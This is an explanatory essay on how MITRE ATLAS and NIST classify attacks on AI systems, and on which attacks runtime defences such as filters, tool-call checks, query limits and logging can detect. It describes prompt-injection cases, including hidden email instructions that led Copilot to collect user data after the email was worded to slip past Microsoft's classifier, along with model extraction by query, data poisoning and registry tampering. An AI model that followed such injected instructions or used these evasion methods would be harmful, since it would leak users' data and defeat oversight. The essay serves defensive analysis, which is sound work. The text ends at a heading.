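# Which attacks on AI systems runtime defences can detect, and which take place before deployment

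## How attack taxonomies and runtime defences are organised

An attack taxonomy is a catalogue that lists ways of attacking computer systems under fixed names, so that investigators can tell whether they have seen the same attack. The best known is ATT&CK, from MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. MITRE (2026) describes it as a knowledge base of adversary tactics and techniques "grounded in real-world observations". It covers company networks, phones and industrial control systems. For AI systems, MITRE has a related catalogue called ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems). Cunningham and Dotter (2026) explain in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE keeps a second catalogue because older security models, though still essential, do not fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces.

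Vendors of runtime defences, the controls that work while an AI system is in use, often describe their products by the ATLAS entries they cover. The value of such a claim depends on what an entry is and what the product does when that kind of attack occurs.

### The parts of the catalogue

ATT&CK and ATLAS use the same building blocks. A tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, such as stealing passwords or getting data out. A technique is a way of achieving that aim, and a sub-technique is a more specific form of a technique. MITRE presents the tactics as the columns of a table called the matrix, with the techniques listed underneath. The most specific level is the procedure, which is one concrete use of a technique, with a particular tool against a particular target. Defences only ever encounter procedures, such as a phishing email with particular wording and a particular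 link.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file behind the matrix, records real attacks as case studies and labels each one an Exercise or an Incident. In one Exercise from 2020, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks attacked a detector that looks for the messages malware exchanges with its operator. They built a model from a published paper, using training data similar to that of their own production model. They then altered malicious samples, queried the model and kept adjusting the samples until it missed them. The matrix classifies building the stand-in as the technique Create Proxy AI Model (a proxy model is one that the attacker holds and uses in place of the target) and altering the samples as the technique Craft Adversarial Data. Both techniques belong to the tactic AI Attack Staging. The procedure is the particular paper, data and alterations the researchers used.

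One of the Incidents concerns VirusTotal, a service where people share suspicious files. Analysts at McAfee noticed a surge of reports about a single ransomware family and traced it to somebody who had used a mutation tool to make variants of the original file and submitted them. Some of the variants could not run, but VirusTotal classified them as the same ransomware.

The remaining component is the mitigation, a defensive measure that MITRE links to the techniques it is said to hinder. A mitigation does not necessarily detect those techniques.

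### One entry, field by field

Nearly every product for defending language models mentions LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051). A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. MITRE describes the attack as malicious input that causes the model to act in unintended ways, often by getting it to ignore its original instructions and follow the attacker's. The entry has three sub-techniques. In Direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the prompt. In Indirect injection, the model reads the prompt from another source, such as a website or a database. In Triggered injection, the prompt stays inactive in the victim's environment until a user's action or some event activates it.

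The file assigns prompt injection to a single tactic, Execution. The fit is loose because MITRE defines Execution as running malicious code, and an injected prompt is usually a few sentences of ordinary language. According to the entry's description, prompt injection can also serve as a way into the system, but the file does not list it under the Initial Access tactic.

The platforms field lists the kinds of system a technique applies to. Its four possible values are Predictive AI (models that label or score things), Generative AI (models that produce text or images), Agentic AI (models that act through tools) and Enterprise (ordinary company IT). Prompt injection is listed under Generative AI and Agentic AI, while its Triggered form is listed only under Agentic AI.

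MITRE also grades techniques by maturity, which *Updates* (2025) defines as the level of evidence behind a technique's use. Feasible means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, Demonstrated means testers have made it work on a real AI system, and Realized means an attacker has used it in a real incident. Prompt injection as a whole is Realized, as is its Direct form. The Indirect and Triggered forms are only Demonstrated, so applying the overall grade to all three forms overstates the evidence for these two.

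The entry lists no mitigations because MITRE stores the links between objects in a separate part of the file. But the descriptions of at least four mitigations address injected instructions. Generative AI Guardrails screen prompts for injection attempts. Generative AI Guidelines are standing instructions to the model, such as to treat retrieved text as untrusted. A third mitigation restricts tool use once untrusted data has entered the model's context, and a fourth cleans the inputs and outputs of an agent's components.

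No technique in ATLAS has a field for detection. For the Enterprise part of ATT&CK alone, by contrast, MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October counts 703 detection strategies and 106 data components, which are kinds of record a defender can collect, such as the start of a process or a login. An ATLAS entry describes what the attacker does, but the reader has to work out which record would show it. A vendor that says its product detects an ATLAS technique is therefore using its own standard for detection.

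### The sixteen columns

The tactics of the July 2026 edition, in matrix order, are these:

| | Tactic | The attacker's aim | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reconnaissance | Learn about the target's AI in order to plan | Searching public websites for the software the target uses |
| 2 | Resource Development | Make, buy or steal what the attack needs | Publishing a poisoned model |
| 3 | Initial Access | Get a first foothold in the system | Phishing |
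| 4 | AI Model Access | Reach the model, whether by queries or with full knowledge of its internals | Using the model's ordinary query interface |
| 5 | Execution | Run malicious code or instructions | Prompt injection |
| 6 | Persistence | Keep the foothold through restarts and changed passwords | Poisoning training data |
| 7 | Privilege Escalation | Gain higher permissions | Breaking out of a sandbox onto the host machine |
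| 8 | Defense Evasion | Avoid detection | Hiding a prompt in text the colour of the background |
| 9 | Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords | Getting an assistant to retrieve passwords from internal documents |
| 10 | Discovery | Learn the environment from inside | Asking an agent which tools it has |
| 11 | Lateral Movement | Move on to other systems and components | Using a stolen access token |
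| 12 | Collection | Gather the models, data and files worth taking | Prompting an assistant for company records |
| 13 | AI Attack Staging | Prepare the attack and fit it to the target model | Training a proxy model |
| 14 | Command and Control | Send orders to compromised systems | Steering the victim's own AI agent |
| 15 | Exfiltration | Get the stolen material out | Copying a model through repeated queries |
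| 16 | Impact | Disrupt, corrupt or discredit the system | Running up the victim's computing bill |

Fourteen of the sixteen come from ATT&CK, and the file gives the ATT&CK number beside each. AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging are ATLAS's own. The two catalogues diverge slightly over time. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April 2026, ATT&CK split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment that month, but the July edition of ATLAS still has the Defense Evasion column.

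This edition of ATLAS contains 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques, compared with 66 and 46 in September 2025. It also contains 37 mitigations. Cunningham and Dotter report that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases, so a count given without its edition soon becomes outdated. Eight techniques appear under more than one tactic (AI Agent Tool Invocation is listed under Execution, Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement), so adding up the techniques under each tactic gives 111 instead of 101.

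By maturity, 45 of the 101 techniques are Realized, 51 are Demonstrated and 5 are Feasible. Researchers and testers have carried out the Demonstrated techniques, which make up more than half of the catalogue, but MITRE has recorded no real attacks that use them. I would not rely too heavily on the individual grades. Extract LLM System Prompt, which means getting a model to reveal its operator's standing instructions, is only Feasible, while a sub-technique for discovering the same instructions, filed under another tactic, is Demonstrated.

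The matrix's columns group techniques by the attacker's aim, not by when or on which machine the attack takes place. Training Data Poisoning is in the sixth column, after Initial Access and Execution, although the poison has to be in the data before the developer trains the model on it. Training a proxy model is in the thirteenth, although an attacker can do it before interacting with the target.

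### The NIST taxonomy

The 2025 edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, NIST AI 100-2, first separates predictive from generative AI. It then classifies attacks by the stage of learning at which they occur (training or deployment), the attacker's goal, and the attacker's access and knowledge. The goals are to disrupt the system's availability, violate the integrity of its outputs, or compromise privacy. For generative AI, NIST adds misuse, which means getting the model to do what its developer meant to prevent. Access ranges from control over some of the training data to only the ability to send queries.

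NIST and ATLAS classify data poisoning and prompt injection differently. NIST lists data poisoning as a training-stage attack, which means a filter on live traffic was not running when it happened. ATLAS lists it as a form of Persistence, a category based on what the attacker gains. ATLAS groups direct and indirect prompt injection as sub-techniques of one entry, while NIST treats them as separate classes because the direct form requires access to the prompt and the indirect form requires control over something the model will read.

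NIST's scheme is narrower than ATLAS, though. It classifies attacks on the learning system itself and has no class for reading the victim's publications, renting a server or stealing a password, all of which ATLAS includes. ATLAS's breadth helps investigators reconstruct a whole campaign, but it also means that much of what ATLAS covers is outside what any one defence can observe.

### What each runtime defence reads

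Only some of the 37 mitigations in MITRE's ATLAS are runtime defences. MITRE tags each mitigation with phases of a system's life, and nine have only pre-deployment tags, including scanning model files for vulnerabilities and verifying their checksums. Many of the other 28 do not watch live traffic either. User training, for example, is tagged with every phase, and code signing is tagged with Deployment. The runtime controls therefore have to be identified from their descriptions, and they are easiest to explain by following one request through an AI assistant.

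An input filter first checks the text of the user's prompt for injection attempts, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), sensitive data, off-topic requests or an unexpected length or format. Some filters apply fixed rules, such as lists of forbidden patterns, while others use a second model to classify or judge the text. MITRE calls the counterpart for predictive models adversarial input detection. It examines an image or a file for signs of tampering before the model processes it, and can also check a series of queries for the pattern of someone optimising an attack step by step.

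Many assistants then fetch documents to base their answers on, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A check on retrieved text scans those documents for untrusted sources, hidden instructions and confidential material before they enter the prompt. An input filter that checks only what the user typed cannot detect these problems.

If the assistant is an agent, its next step may be a tool call, which is a request to search a database, send an email or run a program. Checks at this point cover the tool's name, the arguments, the requester's permissions and, after the call, the result. MITRE advises placing this validation outside the agent, which makes sense because an agent already influenced by a malicious instruction can't reliably assess its own requests. One variant ignores the call's content and tracks only whether untrusted data has entered the model's working text. If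 it has, the variant blocks automatic tool use or asks the user to confirm. For high-stakes actions, a person may have to approve every call, relying on what the approval screen shows.

The output filter comes last and checks the model's answer for personal data, passwords, harmful content, unsupported claims and unsafe code. All the checks so far can work as inline controls, which sit in the traffic's path and can block it.

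Query limits also operate in the request path, but they count requests per user, key, device or customer and do not need to inspect the content. They count over seconds to limit bursts and over longer periods to enforce quotas. A related control caps the tokens (the units of text that a model processes), running time, tool calls, repeated attempts and money that a single job may use. MITRE notes that query limits may not protect against attacks that need few requests or attacks on an offline copy of the model.

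Telemetry logging stores all of this for later. MITRE recommends recording the inputs and outputs of a deployed model and, for agents, the intermediate steps, the data accessed, the tools used, the installation commands and the identity of the agent. Security teams monitor these records alongside others unrelated to AI, which cover logins, programs starting on servers, network connections and changes to cloud accounts. Software searches the combined records for suspicious patterns, and an analyst reviews the results.

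These ordinary records can reveal some attacks that AI filters miss. Of the 101 ATLAS techniques, 28 refer to a counterpart in ATT&CK, including phishing, the abuse of valid accounts and dumping passwords from a computer's memory. A prompt filter has no data about a memory dump, but the company's existing monitoring may well have some. For these techniques, ATT&CK's detection strategies offer a starting point that ATLAS lacks.

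### Blocking, alerting, logging and hindering

Suppose a company's assistant reads incoming email and can also send email. An attacker emails the company a message with hidden text that tells the assistant to forward last month's invoices to an outside address. Four things might count as the defence "addressing" this attack.

*Blocking* means stopping the action before it takes effect. A check on retrieved text removes the hidden instruction, or a check on tool calls stops the mail, so the invoices are not sent. Only an inline control can do this, and it has to decide immediately, usually without knowing what happens next.

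*Alerting* means telling someone that an attack appears to be under way. For example, the assistant sends the invoices and a warning appears in the security team's queue. An alert's value depends on how soon someone reads it and what they can still undo. They can easily cancel a stolen key, for instance, but would have difficulty recalling a sent email.

*Logging* means recording activity without assessing it. The log shows when the assistant sent a message with an attachment, and to which address. If the company later learns of the theft, that entry may explain it, but the entry prompts no response until somebody searches for it. MITRE notes that logging can also deter attackers who want to remain unnoticed, even if nobody reads the log.

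*Hindering* an attack means making it harder, more expensive or less rewarding without recognising it. For example, if the administrator never gave the assistant permission to write to outside addresses, the attack fails, but the company may never find out that anyone tried. Query limits hinder an attacker who copies a model through thousands of questions by adding days to the work, whether or not anybody suspects theft. Giving out less information with each answer, for instance by withholding a predictive model's confidence scores, also hinders this kind of copying.

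Good systems combine these responses. If a block leaves no log, the attacker can try variations unnoticed, and a log that nobody searches is of little use. ATLAS calls all four responses mitigations, although guardrails block requests, telemetry logging records activity, and query limits hinder attackers. When MITRE links a mitigation to a technique, the link alone doesn't show which response a buyer would get. The product's name doesn't show it either, since the same filter can block in one company and only alert in another. Every wrongly blocked request annoys a legitimate user immediately, and an administrator who has had enough complaints can switch the filter from blocking to alerting without changing anything else about it.

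## Three meanings of "before deployment"

Whether a defence can block an attack step, raise an alert about it or even log it depends on where and when the step takes place. Saying that a step happens "before deployment" can mean that it takes place away from the victim's systems, that it prepares for a later attack, or that the victim has not yet put the AI system into use. One of these can be true of a step while the other two are false.

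### Place, attack phase and life cycle

*Place* is the equipment on which a step happens. An attacker who downloads a public model and studies it at home uses a machine the victim cannot see. An attacker who uploads a file to a public dataset site uses a third party's service, so the site's operator has a record of the upload but the victim normally doesn't. An attacker who queries the victim's chatbot or changes a file on the victim's server acts on the target. The target includes the systems where a company trains and stores its models, as well as the product its customers use.

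Where an attack happens often varies between procedures of the same technique. MITRE notes, for example, that attackers can check whether an attack works either through the victim's query interface or on an offline copy of the model. A company usually doesn't know when someone downloads its published models and data, but if it hosts the files itself, it gets some information about who downloaded them.

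*Attack phase* is the role a step plays in the attack, either preparation or execution. A preparation step makes a later step possible or more likely to succeed, and an execution step acts on the victim to get what the attacker wants. (The ATLAS tactic called Execution is narrower.) *Attacker-side preparation* happens entirely on equipment that the defender neither controls nor observes. *Target-touching preparation* sends queries or other traffic to the system the attacker plans to attack.

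Rented computers also count as attacker-side, although their owner may notice the attacker's activity. MITRE mentions attackers who develop their attacks on free or rented cloud machines and spread the work over several accounts to avoid detection, which at that point means detection by the cloud provider.

*Life cycle* refers to the state of the AI system when the step occurs. MITRE uses six phases to tag mitigations: Business and Data Understanding, Data Preparation, AI Model Engineering, AI Model Evaluation, Deployment, and Monitoring and Maintenance. The first four cover building the system, and the last two cover using it. ATLAS techniques have no phase tags.

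Developers usually repeat these phases. While customers use one version of a chatbot, engineers may be training the next version on the customers' feedback, and MITRE counts manipulating feedback as a form of training data poisoning. Someone who floods a live chatbot with dishonest ratings acts on the deployed version but damages the next one, so "before deployment" is unclear unless the speaker names the version.

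### Five attack steps compared

The table places five steps by all three measures and adds the tactic under which ATLAS files each one.

| Step | Place | Attack phase | Life of the AI system | ATLAS tactic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a proxy model from public weights | Attacker's machine | Preparation | Any time | AI Attack Staging |
| Copying a model by querying it | Target, then attacker's machine | Preparation, unless the copy is the goal | In use | AI Attack Staging; Exfiltration |
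| Publishing a poisoned dataset | Third party's service | Preparation | Before training of the affected model | Resource Development |
| Tampering with a model file in the victim's registry | Target | Execution | Before the altered version goes into use | Initial Access; AI Attack Staging; Persistence |
| Sending a prompt injection | Target | Execution | In use | Execution |

Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and many developers publish theirs. An attacker who downloads such a model can calculate which changes to an input will make it produce a wrong answer. If the downloaded model is similar enough to the target, the same input will probably make the target produce a wrong answer too. The attacker can prepare such inputs while the target is in use, or even before it exists if they correctly guess which public model the victim will build on.

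Copying by query also produces a proxy. The attacker sends the victim's model many inputs, collects the answers, and trains a separate model to give the same ones. Although the training happens offline, the queries go to a live system. According to a case study in MITRE's file, the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax sent over 16 million queries to Anthropic's model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

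Those companies wanted the copy itself, to give their own models Claude's abilities. Another attacker might send identical queries to make a copy to practise on before a later attack. MITRE lists the first case as *Extract AI Model*, under Exfiltration, and the second as *Train Proxy via Replication*, under AI Attack Staging, and describes the querying in almost the same words in both. The victim receives the same traffic either way, so a defender who sees only the queries cannot tell which entry applies.

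The two ways of getting a proxy model need different defences. PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces an earlier edition of ATLAS, lists telemetry logging among the mitigations for copying by query. Its entry for downloaded models, *Use Pre-Trained Model*, lists only one mitigation, publishing less technical information. Both entries are sub-techniques of Create Proxy AI Model, so a vendor that claims to cover the parent technique may cover only copying by query, which involves the victim's systems.

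An attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset does not have to contact the victim. The attacker changes some samples or labels, uploads the result, and waits for a developer to train on it. Some large datasets are only lists of web addresses. MITRE describes attackers who buy expired domains on these lists and replace the original data with poisoned examples.

An intruder can also poison training data inside the victim's own pipeline, the chain of systems that collects data and trains the model, by editing the data directly. Either way, poisoning happens before deployment in the life-cycle sense. That sense covers only when an attack happens, but whether the company can see it also depends on where it happens. If an intruder edits data in the company's own pipeline, its access logs may show who changed the files.

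The registry in the fourth row is the store from which a company's software fetches models to run. MITRE describes a version of this attack on container images, which are packages holding a program and everything it needs, sometimes including an AI model. The attacker uploads a manipulated image under the name of an existing one. The company's automated deployment software then fetches it, so the company itself puts the tampered model into service. Calling this step execution is a judgement, since the harm comes later, but the intruder is already altering the victim's property.

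The prompt injection is the only one of these attacks that does not happen "before deployment" in any sense. Someone still has to write the prompt first, though. MITRE's case studies list this as a separate step under Resource Development, and it can take place entirely on the attacker's machine.

### Three conditions for detection

A runtime defence can detect an attack step only if all of these conditions hold:

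1. *Channel:* the step leaves a signal on a channel that the defence reads, such as the stream of prompts or a server's log.
2. *Timing:* the defence is running at that time.
3. *Contrast:* the signal differs enough from legitimate use.

Where an attack takes place largely determines whether there is a channel, and the life-cycle stage at which it takes place largely determines the timing. The attack phase has no direct counterpart in the list. Queries sent to prepare an attack are recorded in the same log as queries sent to do harm.

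MITRE's guidance on ordinary intrusions has similar elements. MITRE (2017) describes a method in which defenders identify the relevant sensors, then build detection rules around attackers' behaviour and test those rules by imitating attackers. MITRE's *Active Defense Capability Set Technical Manual* covers time, behaviour and "cyber terrain" (the machines and networks involved) together in its step on filtering data sources.

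*TTP-Based Hunting* (Daszczyszak, Ellis and colleagues, 2019) sets out a related method for US Cyber Command, the American military's command for operations in computer networks. MITRE explains in its summary that the method works because attackers who have broken in have relatively few techniques to choose from, and they use those techniques on systems the victim owns. Activity on the victim's own systems gives defenders something to record. Tampering in the registry happens on those systems, but building a proxy from public weights does not.

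#### When only the channel is missing

Suppose an attacker wants a company's image classifier to mislabel a photograph. The attacker changes a few pixels, checks the answer, keeps the change if it helped, and repeats this thousands of times. If the attacker uses the company's query interface, the company receives thousands of nearly identical pictures, which few customers would send. MITRE points out that the victim may be monitoring the interface, and adversarial input detection can look for this pattern.

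Now suppose the attacker does the same work on a proxy. The pattern would be just as obvious to the company's detector if the trial pictures reached it. But those thousands of pictures exist only on the attacker's disk, and the company may receive only the finished one.

A channel can also be missing because the company has not connected it to its monitoring. When an intruder overwrites a model in the registry, the registry's log may contain a clear record of the change, but a filter that checks only prompts will miss it. The company can close this gap by connecting the log to its monitoring, whereas no product will give it access to the attacker's disk. A useful coverage claim would distinguish gaps the company can close from those it cannot.

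Finding the right channel takes some work. MITRE has a separate catalogue of defences, D3FEND, which connects attacks to defences through artifacts, the digital objects that both involve. But its pages for the two ATLAS entries on copying a model by querying it, *Train Proxy via Replication* and *Extract AI Model*, don't define any artifacts yet.

#### When only the timing is wrong

Suppose a company plans to start monitoring its model registry on the day it launches its assistant. Two weeks before the launch, an intruder logs in at night from an unfamiliar address and replaces the model. The monitoring software could have detected this, because it reads the registry's events and the replacement looks nothing like the engineers' normal uploads, but it was not yet switched on.

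Stored records make this condition less strict. If the registry kept its log and the monitoring software searches old entries when it starts, the company can still discover the replacement, perhaps before any customer uses the model. Inline controls cannot do this, because they act on traffic only as it passes. The tampered model may also behave suspiciously once it is in use, but that behaviour is a new event, and detecting it is a different task from detecting the tampering.

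#### When only the contrast is too small

In one of MITRE's case studies, researchers attacked Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work, by sending a Microsoft 365 user an email with instructions for Copilot hidden in it. They worded the email as ordinary business text to get it past Microsoft's classifier for indirect prompt injection. Copilot's retrieval system took in the email, and when the user later asked Copilot for something, Copilot followed the instructions and collected sensitive data from the user's account.

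The email arrived while the product was in use, on a channel that Microsoft's defence was built to read, but it went undetected because it looked too much like the other business emails in the inbox. Attempts to copy a model by querying it can go undetected for the same reason. MITRE notes that commercial resellers of AI access mix traffic from many accounts and cloud platforms, which makes malicious queries difficult to pick out.

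Contrast is a matter of degree, whereas channel and timing are usually yes-or-no questions. A company can make its classifier more sensitive and catch more emails like this one, but it will also get more false alarms. Contrast also depends on what normal use looks like. An instruction to forward invoices would be odd in a poetry app but routine in an accounts department, so the same detector may work well in one company and badly in another.

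### Why the tactic does not settle place or time

A tactic is the attacker's aim, which MITRE calls the "why" of a technique. Two attackers can have the same aim and act in different places, and one action can serve several aims. Vendors often present their coverage by tactic, but this is a poor guide to what a runtime defence can detect.

Both situations occur among the five steps in the table. AI Attack Staging includes building a proxy on the attacker's machine, querying a live target, and tampering inside the victim's registry. MITRE writes that some of the tactic's techniques "can be performed in an offline manner", which implies that others are not offline. The registry tampering falls under three tactics, since it can be described as getting in, adapting the attack to the target or keeping a foothold.

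Even exfiltration can happen without suspicious traffic on the victim's network. In one of MITRE's case studies, researchers at the security company Skyld recovered AI models from the Google Photos app for Android by taking apart the app package and intercepting files as the app loaded them. MITRE files this step under Exfiltration. Google had already distributed the models inside the app, so the researchers could extract them from their own copy.

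The tactic is also a poor guide to attack phase. In another case, a group called Storm-2139 sold access to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service through stolen accounts, and customers used the service to make abusive images of celebrities and others. MITRE classifies making those images as AI Attack Staging, although the images were the customers' goal.

Attacks don't have to follow the order of the columns either. O'Reilly's *The Adversary’s Modus Operandi* explains that attackers use ATT&CK's tactics in different orders depending on the target and on their own skills and resources. The same applies to ATLAS. In the Copilot case, after the email reached the inbox, the attack went through Defense Evasion (column 8), Persistence (6), Execution (5), Collection (12) and then Defense Evasion (8) again.

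However, Reconnaissance and Resource Development do indicate a phase, since their definitions refer to planning and supporting later operations. MITRE's *Pre-compromise*, an ATT&CK entry on defensive measures, calls them phases of an attack. MITRE's *PRE Matrix*, also part of ATT&CK, lists 12 techniques for Reconnaissance and 9 for Resource Development and describes them as taking place outside the victim's environment.

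MITRE records that statement about place as a platform called PRE, in the same field as Windows and Linux, rather than through the tactics. PRE is left over from a separate catalogue, PRE-ATT&CK. According to *MITRE ATT&CK* (Wachhaus, 2021), that catalogue appeared in 2017 with 15 tactics and 148 techniques and became part of the main one in October 2020. A copy kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, shows that the old catalogue had a field for whether common defences could detect a technique.

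ATLAS has neither that field nor a PRE platform. Its Reconnaissance column includes Active Scanning, in which the attacker probes the victim's systems directly, for example by emailing a company's service address to find out whether an AI agent answers. MITRE distinguishes this from reconnaissance that involves no contact with the victim. A buyer who excludes the whole column as undetectable would therefore excuse a vendor from detecting messages that arrive in the company's own inbox.

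Even ATT&CK's "pre-compromise" refers to the time before an attacker gets in. By then, a company may have had its assistant in service for years with every runtime defence switched on.

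## The claim that preparation cannot be detected

The security company Expel monitors its customers' systems for intruders, a service called managed detection and response. In August 2026, *Mapping AI detections to MITRE ATLAS* (Crone, 2026) reported that Expel's detections cover 13 of the 16 tactics in the ATLAS matrix. Crone calls the other three, Reconnaissance, Resource Development and AI Attack Staging, "structural zeros". Expel has no plans to cover them, because in Crone's view no security team could.

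If Crone is right, every vendor will score zero in these columns, so buyers should ignore the columns when they compare vendors. If Crone is wrong, the claim is an excuse for a gap that a competitor could partly close.

### Expel's argument

Expel's detections are rules that raise an alert when a customer's records show a certain pattern. Expel labels each AI-related detection with one primary ATLAS technique, based on the behaviour the detection observed rather than the intent an analyst suspects. The records come from customers' ordinary systems and, for customers with early access, from Claude Enterprise, the business version of Anthropic's assistant. The Claude records cover logins, settings, the text of prompts and the assistant's use of tools.

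The case for the three zeros has two premises and a conclusion:

1. All three tactics describe work that attackers do on their own side, before they touch the customer's environment.
2. A security team sees only what happens in the environments it monitors.
3. Therefore no security team can detect these tactics from the customer's environment.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, and Crone's two examples fit them well. An attacker who reads a company's documentation on their own machine, or trains a proxy model in their own lab, creates no record that the company could collect. But to justify an empty column, Premise 1 has to hold for every technique the column covers, because a single technique that reaches the customer's systems would give a security team something to detect.

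Premise 2 is hard to dispute, but the boundary of an "environment" can move. Claude runs on computers that Expel's customers neither own nor control, yet Expel can read their employees' prompts because Anthropic makes those records available to business customers. In practice, a company's monitored environment is whatever records it can obtain, including records from other companies' machines. Activity that is invisible today may therefore become visible once someone agrees to share records of it.

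### What the tactics include

Of the three tactics, Premise 1 best fits MITRE's definition of Resource Development, which covers creating, buying or stealing what an attack needs. It fits Reconnaissance less well, because that tactic includes gathering information "actively or passively", and active gathering involves contact with the victim. It fits AI Attack Staging worst. MITRE defines that tactic as using knowledge of and "access to the target system" to tailor the attack, and its examples include poisoning the target model. An attacker with that access has already touched the customer's environment.

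MITRE says that "some" staging techniques can be performed offline and are "thus difficult to mitigate". The difficulty comes from working offline, so it does not apply to staging on a live system.

One of MITRE's case studies shows staging after a break-in. APT28, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence, took over an official email account and used it to send a phishing email in the name of a government ministry's representative. The attachment contained malware called LAMEHUG. Once running on the victim's computer, it sent plain-language requests to Qwen 2.5 Coder, a public model hosted on Hugging Face, and the model returned commands. The malware used these to collect system information and search the Documents, Desktop and Downloads folders, then sent what it found to the attackers.

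MITRE lists the generation of those commands as AI Attack Staging. In this case the step came after Execution and before Collection, on a machine the attackers had already infected, and the requests left from the victim's network. A security team monitoring the machine or its connections could have observed the requests, though it might have missed them, since MITRE notes that such prompts can blend in with normal traffic. That difficulty does not support Crone's claim that defenders have nothing to observe.

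### The 24 techniques, sorted by who can see them

The July 2026 edition of ATLAS has 24 techniques under the three tactics: 8 under Reconnaissance, 10 under Resource Development and 6 under AI Attack Staging. The sorting below is a judgement based on MITRE's descriptions. Most techniques have quieter and more visible forms, and the table gives one of each. "Nobody" in the table means nobody except the attacker.

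| Technique | Tactic | Quietest form | Most visible form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire Infrastructure | Resource Development | Nobody: printing a pattern that confuses cameras | Third party: renting a cloud server |
| Develop Capabilities | Resource Development | Nobody: writing code alone | Third party: writing code with a hosted AI model |
| LLM Prompt Crafting | Resource Development | Nobody: trying prompts on a local model | Target: trying prompts on its live assistant |
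| Retrieval Content Crafting | Resource Development | Nobody: writing the document alone | Third party: writing it with a hosted AI model |
| Stage Capabilities | Resource Development | Nobody: putting files on the attacker's own server | Third party: putting them on a code-sharing site |
| Create Proxy AI Model | AI Attack Staging | Nobody: training on data already gathered | Target: collecting its model's answers |
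| Manipulate AI Model | AI Attack Staging | Nobody: altering the attacker's own copy | Target: altering a model on its systems |
| Verify Attack | AI Attack Staging | Nobody: testing on an offline copy | Target: sending test queries |
| Craft Adversarial Data | AI Attack Staging | Nobody: refining inputs on a proxy | Target: refining them on its live model |
| Generate Deepfakes | AI Attack Staging | Nobody: running open-source software | Third party: using a hosted image or voice service |
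| Generate Malicious Commands | AI Attack Staging | Nobody: using a local model | Target: using a model in its environment |
| Search Open Technical Databases | Reconnaissance | Third party: reading papers on a preprint site | Target: reading the company's own technical blog |
| Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis | Reconnaissance | Third party: reading published attack research | Third party: downloading attack code |
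| Search Application Repositories | Reconnaissance | Third party: searching an app store | Third party: the same search |
| Gather RAG-Indexed Targets | Reconnaissance | Third party: reading a software supplier's documentation | Target: asking its assistant about its sources |
| Gather Victim Identity Information | Reconnaissance | Third party: buying leaked data | Target: getting details from its staff |
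| Search Open Websites/Domains | Reconnaissance | Third party: using a search engine | Target: opening pages on its own domain |
| Acquire Public AI Artifacts | Resource Development | Third party: downloading from a public model site | Target: downloading from its own server |
| Obtain Capabilities | Resource Development | Third party: downloading a tool | Third party: signing up for an AI service |
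| Establish Accounts | Resource Development | Third party: registering elsewhere | Target: registering for its own service |
| Publish Hallucinated Entities | Resource Development | Third party: registering a software package name that AI models invent | Third party: the same registration |
| Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts | Resource Development | Third party: uploading to a public site | Third party: the same upload |
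| Active Scanning | Reconnaissance | Target: probing its systems | Target: the same probe |
| Search Victim-Owned Websites | Reconnaissance | Target: visiting its website | Target: the same visit |

In their quietest forms, 11 of the 24 techniques are visible only to the attacker, 11 are visible to a third party and 2 are visible to the target. In their most visible forms, 10 are visible to a third party and 14 to the target. Premise 1 is false as a general statement because 14 techniques have at least one form that leaves a record with the target. But 22 techniques have a form that never reaches the target, so no vendor can promise to detect them every time.

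The claim is much more accurate for one of the three columns than for the other two. Seven of the ten Resource Development techniques never touch the target, so Expel's figure of zero is close to right there. But six of the eight Reconnaissance techniques can touch it, as can five of the six in AI Attack Staging, the column specific to AI.

One of MITRE's case studies includes an example of Reconnaissance that was visible to a third party. A search engine query listed organisations with a service portal from Atlassian, a software company, as potential targets. The search engine received the query, but the organisations in the results received nothing unless somebody clicked through to their pages.

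### How Expel could defend the three zeros

Crone could reply that a record at the target is not a detection. An attacker who opens a company's website looks like any other visitor. The same is often true of someone who reads the company's blog, opens a page on its domain, downloads a model it has published or registers an account. Five of the 14 techniques that can reach the target are no more conspicuous than this, and most companies could reasonably treat them as undetectable.

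The other nine include probing the company's systems, asking its assistant which documents it draws on, sending its model thousands of trial inputs and altering a model file. Detecting these is possible but may be unreliable, because a legitimate user could do some of them and a careful attacker can verify an attack with only a few queries.

The claim can also be defended by considering the kind of customer Expel has. Companies that use Claude do not run their own model, and MITRE points out that attackers can look for jailbreaks through a model provider's interface and then target applications built on the same model. An attacker who practises on Claude with their own account sends the tests to Anthropic, not to the company they plan to attack. For such a company, much of AI Attack Staging does happen outside its own systems. If a bank runs its own fraud model, however, an attacker without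 a copy of that model has to test on the bank's system or settle for a proxy model.

Expel's labelling rules could also leave the AI Attack Staging column empty without any gap in detection. Copying a model through queries, for example, can count as either Exfiltration or AI Attack Staging. If a vendor gives each detection one primary technique, which is a sensible way to avoid double counting, it has to choose between the two tactics. When it chooses Exfiltration, the staging column stays at zero even though the same alert would reveal an attacker who is preparing.

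### Runtime measures against staging

MITRE's descriptions of mitigations also count against premise 1, because several runtime measures address activities in these columns. Query limits and adversarial input detection both act on queries to a live model. These include the queries in Black-Box Optimization, the form of Craft Adversarial Data in which the attacker refines an input by querying a model whose internals are hidden. Access control for production models includes monitoring the queries they receive, which would include the test queries in Verify Attack and Black-Box Optimization.

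Guardrails can block malicious code in a model's output, so they would hinder an attacker who uses the victim's own model for Generate Malicious Commands, but not one who uses a model on Hugging Face. PromptRiskDB also links telemetry logging to Train Proxy via Replication, which suggests that this technique can involve queries to the victim's model, since monitoring queries would otherwise make no sense as a defence. Neither example shows that the measures work well.

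### A second vendor with a different reason

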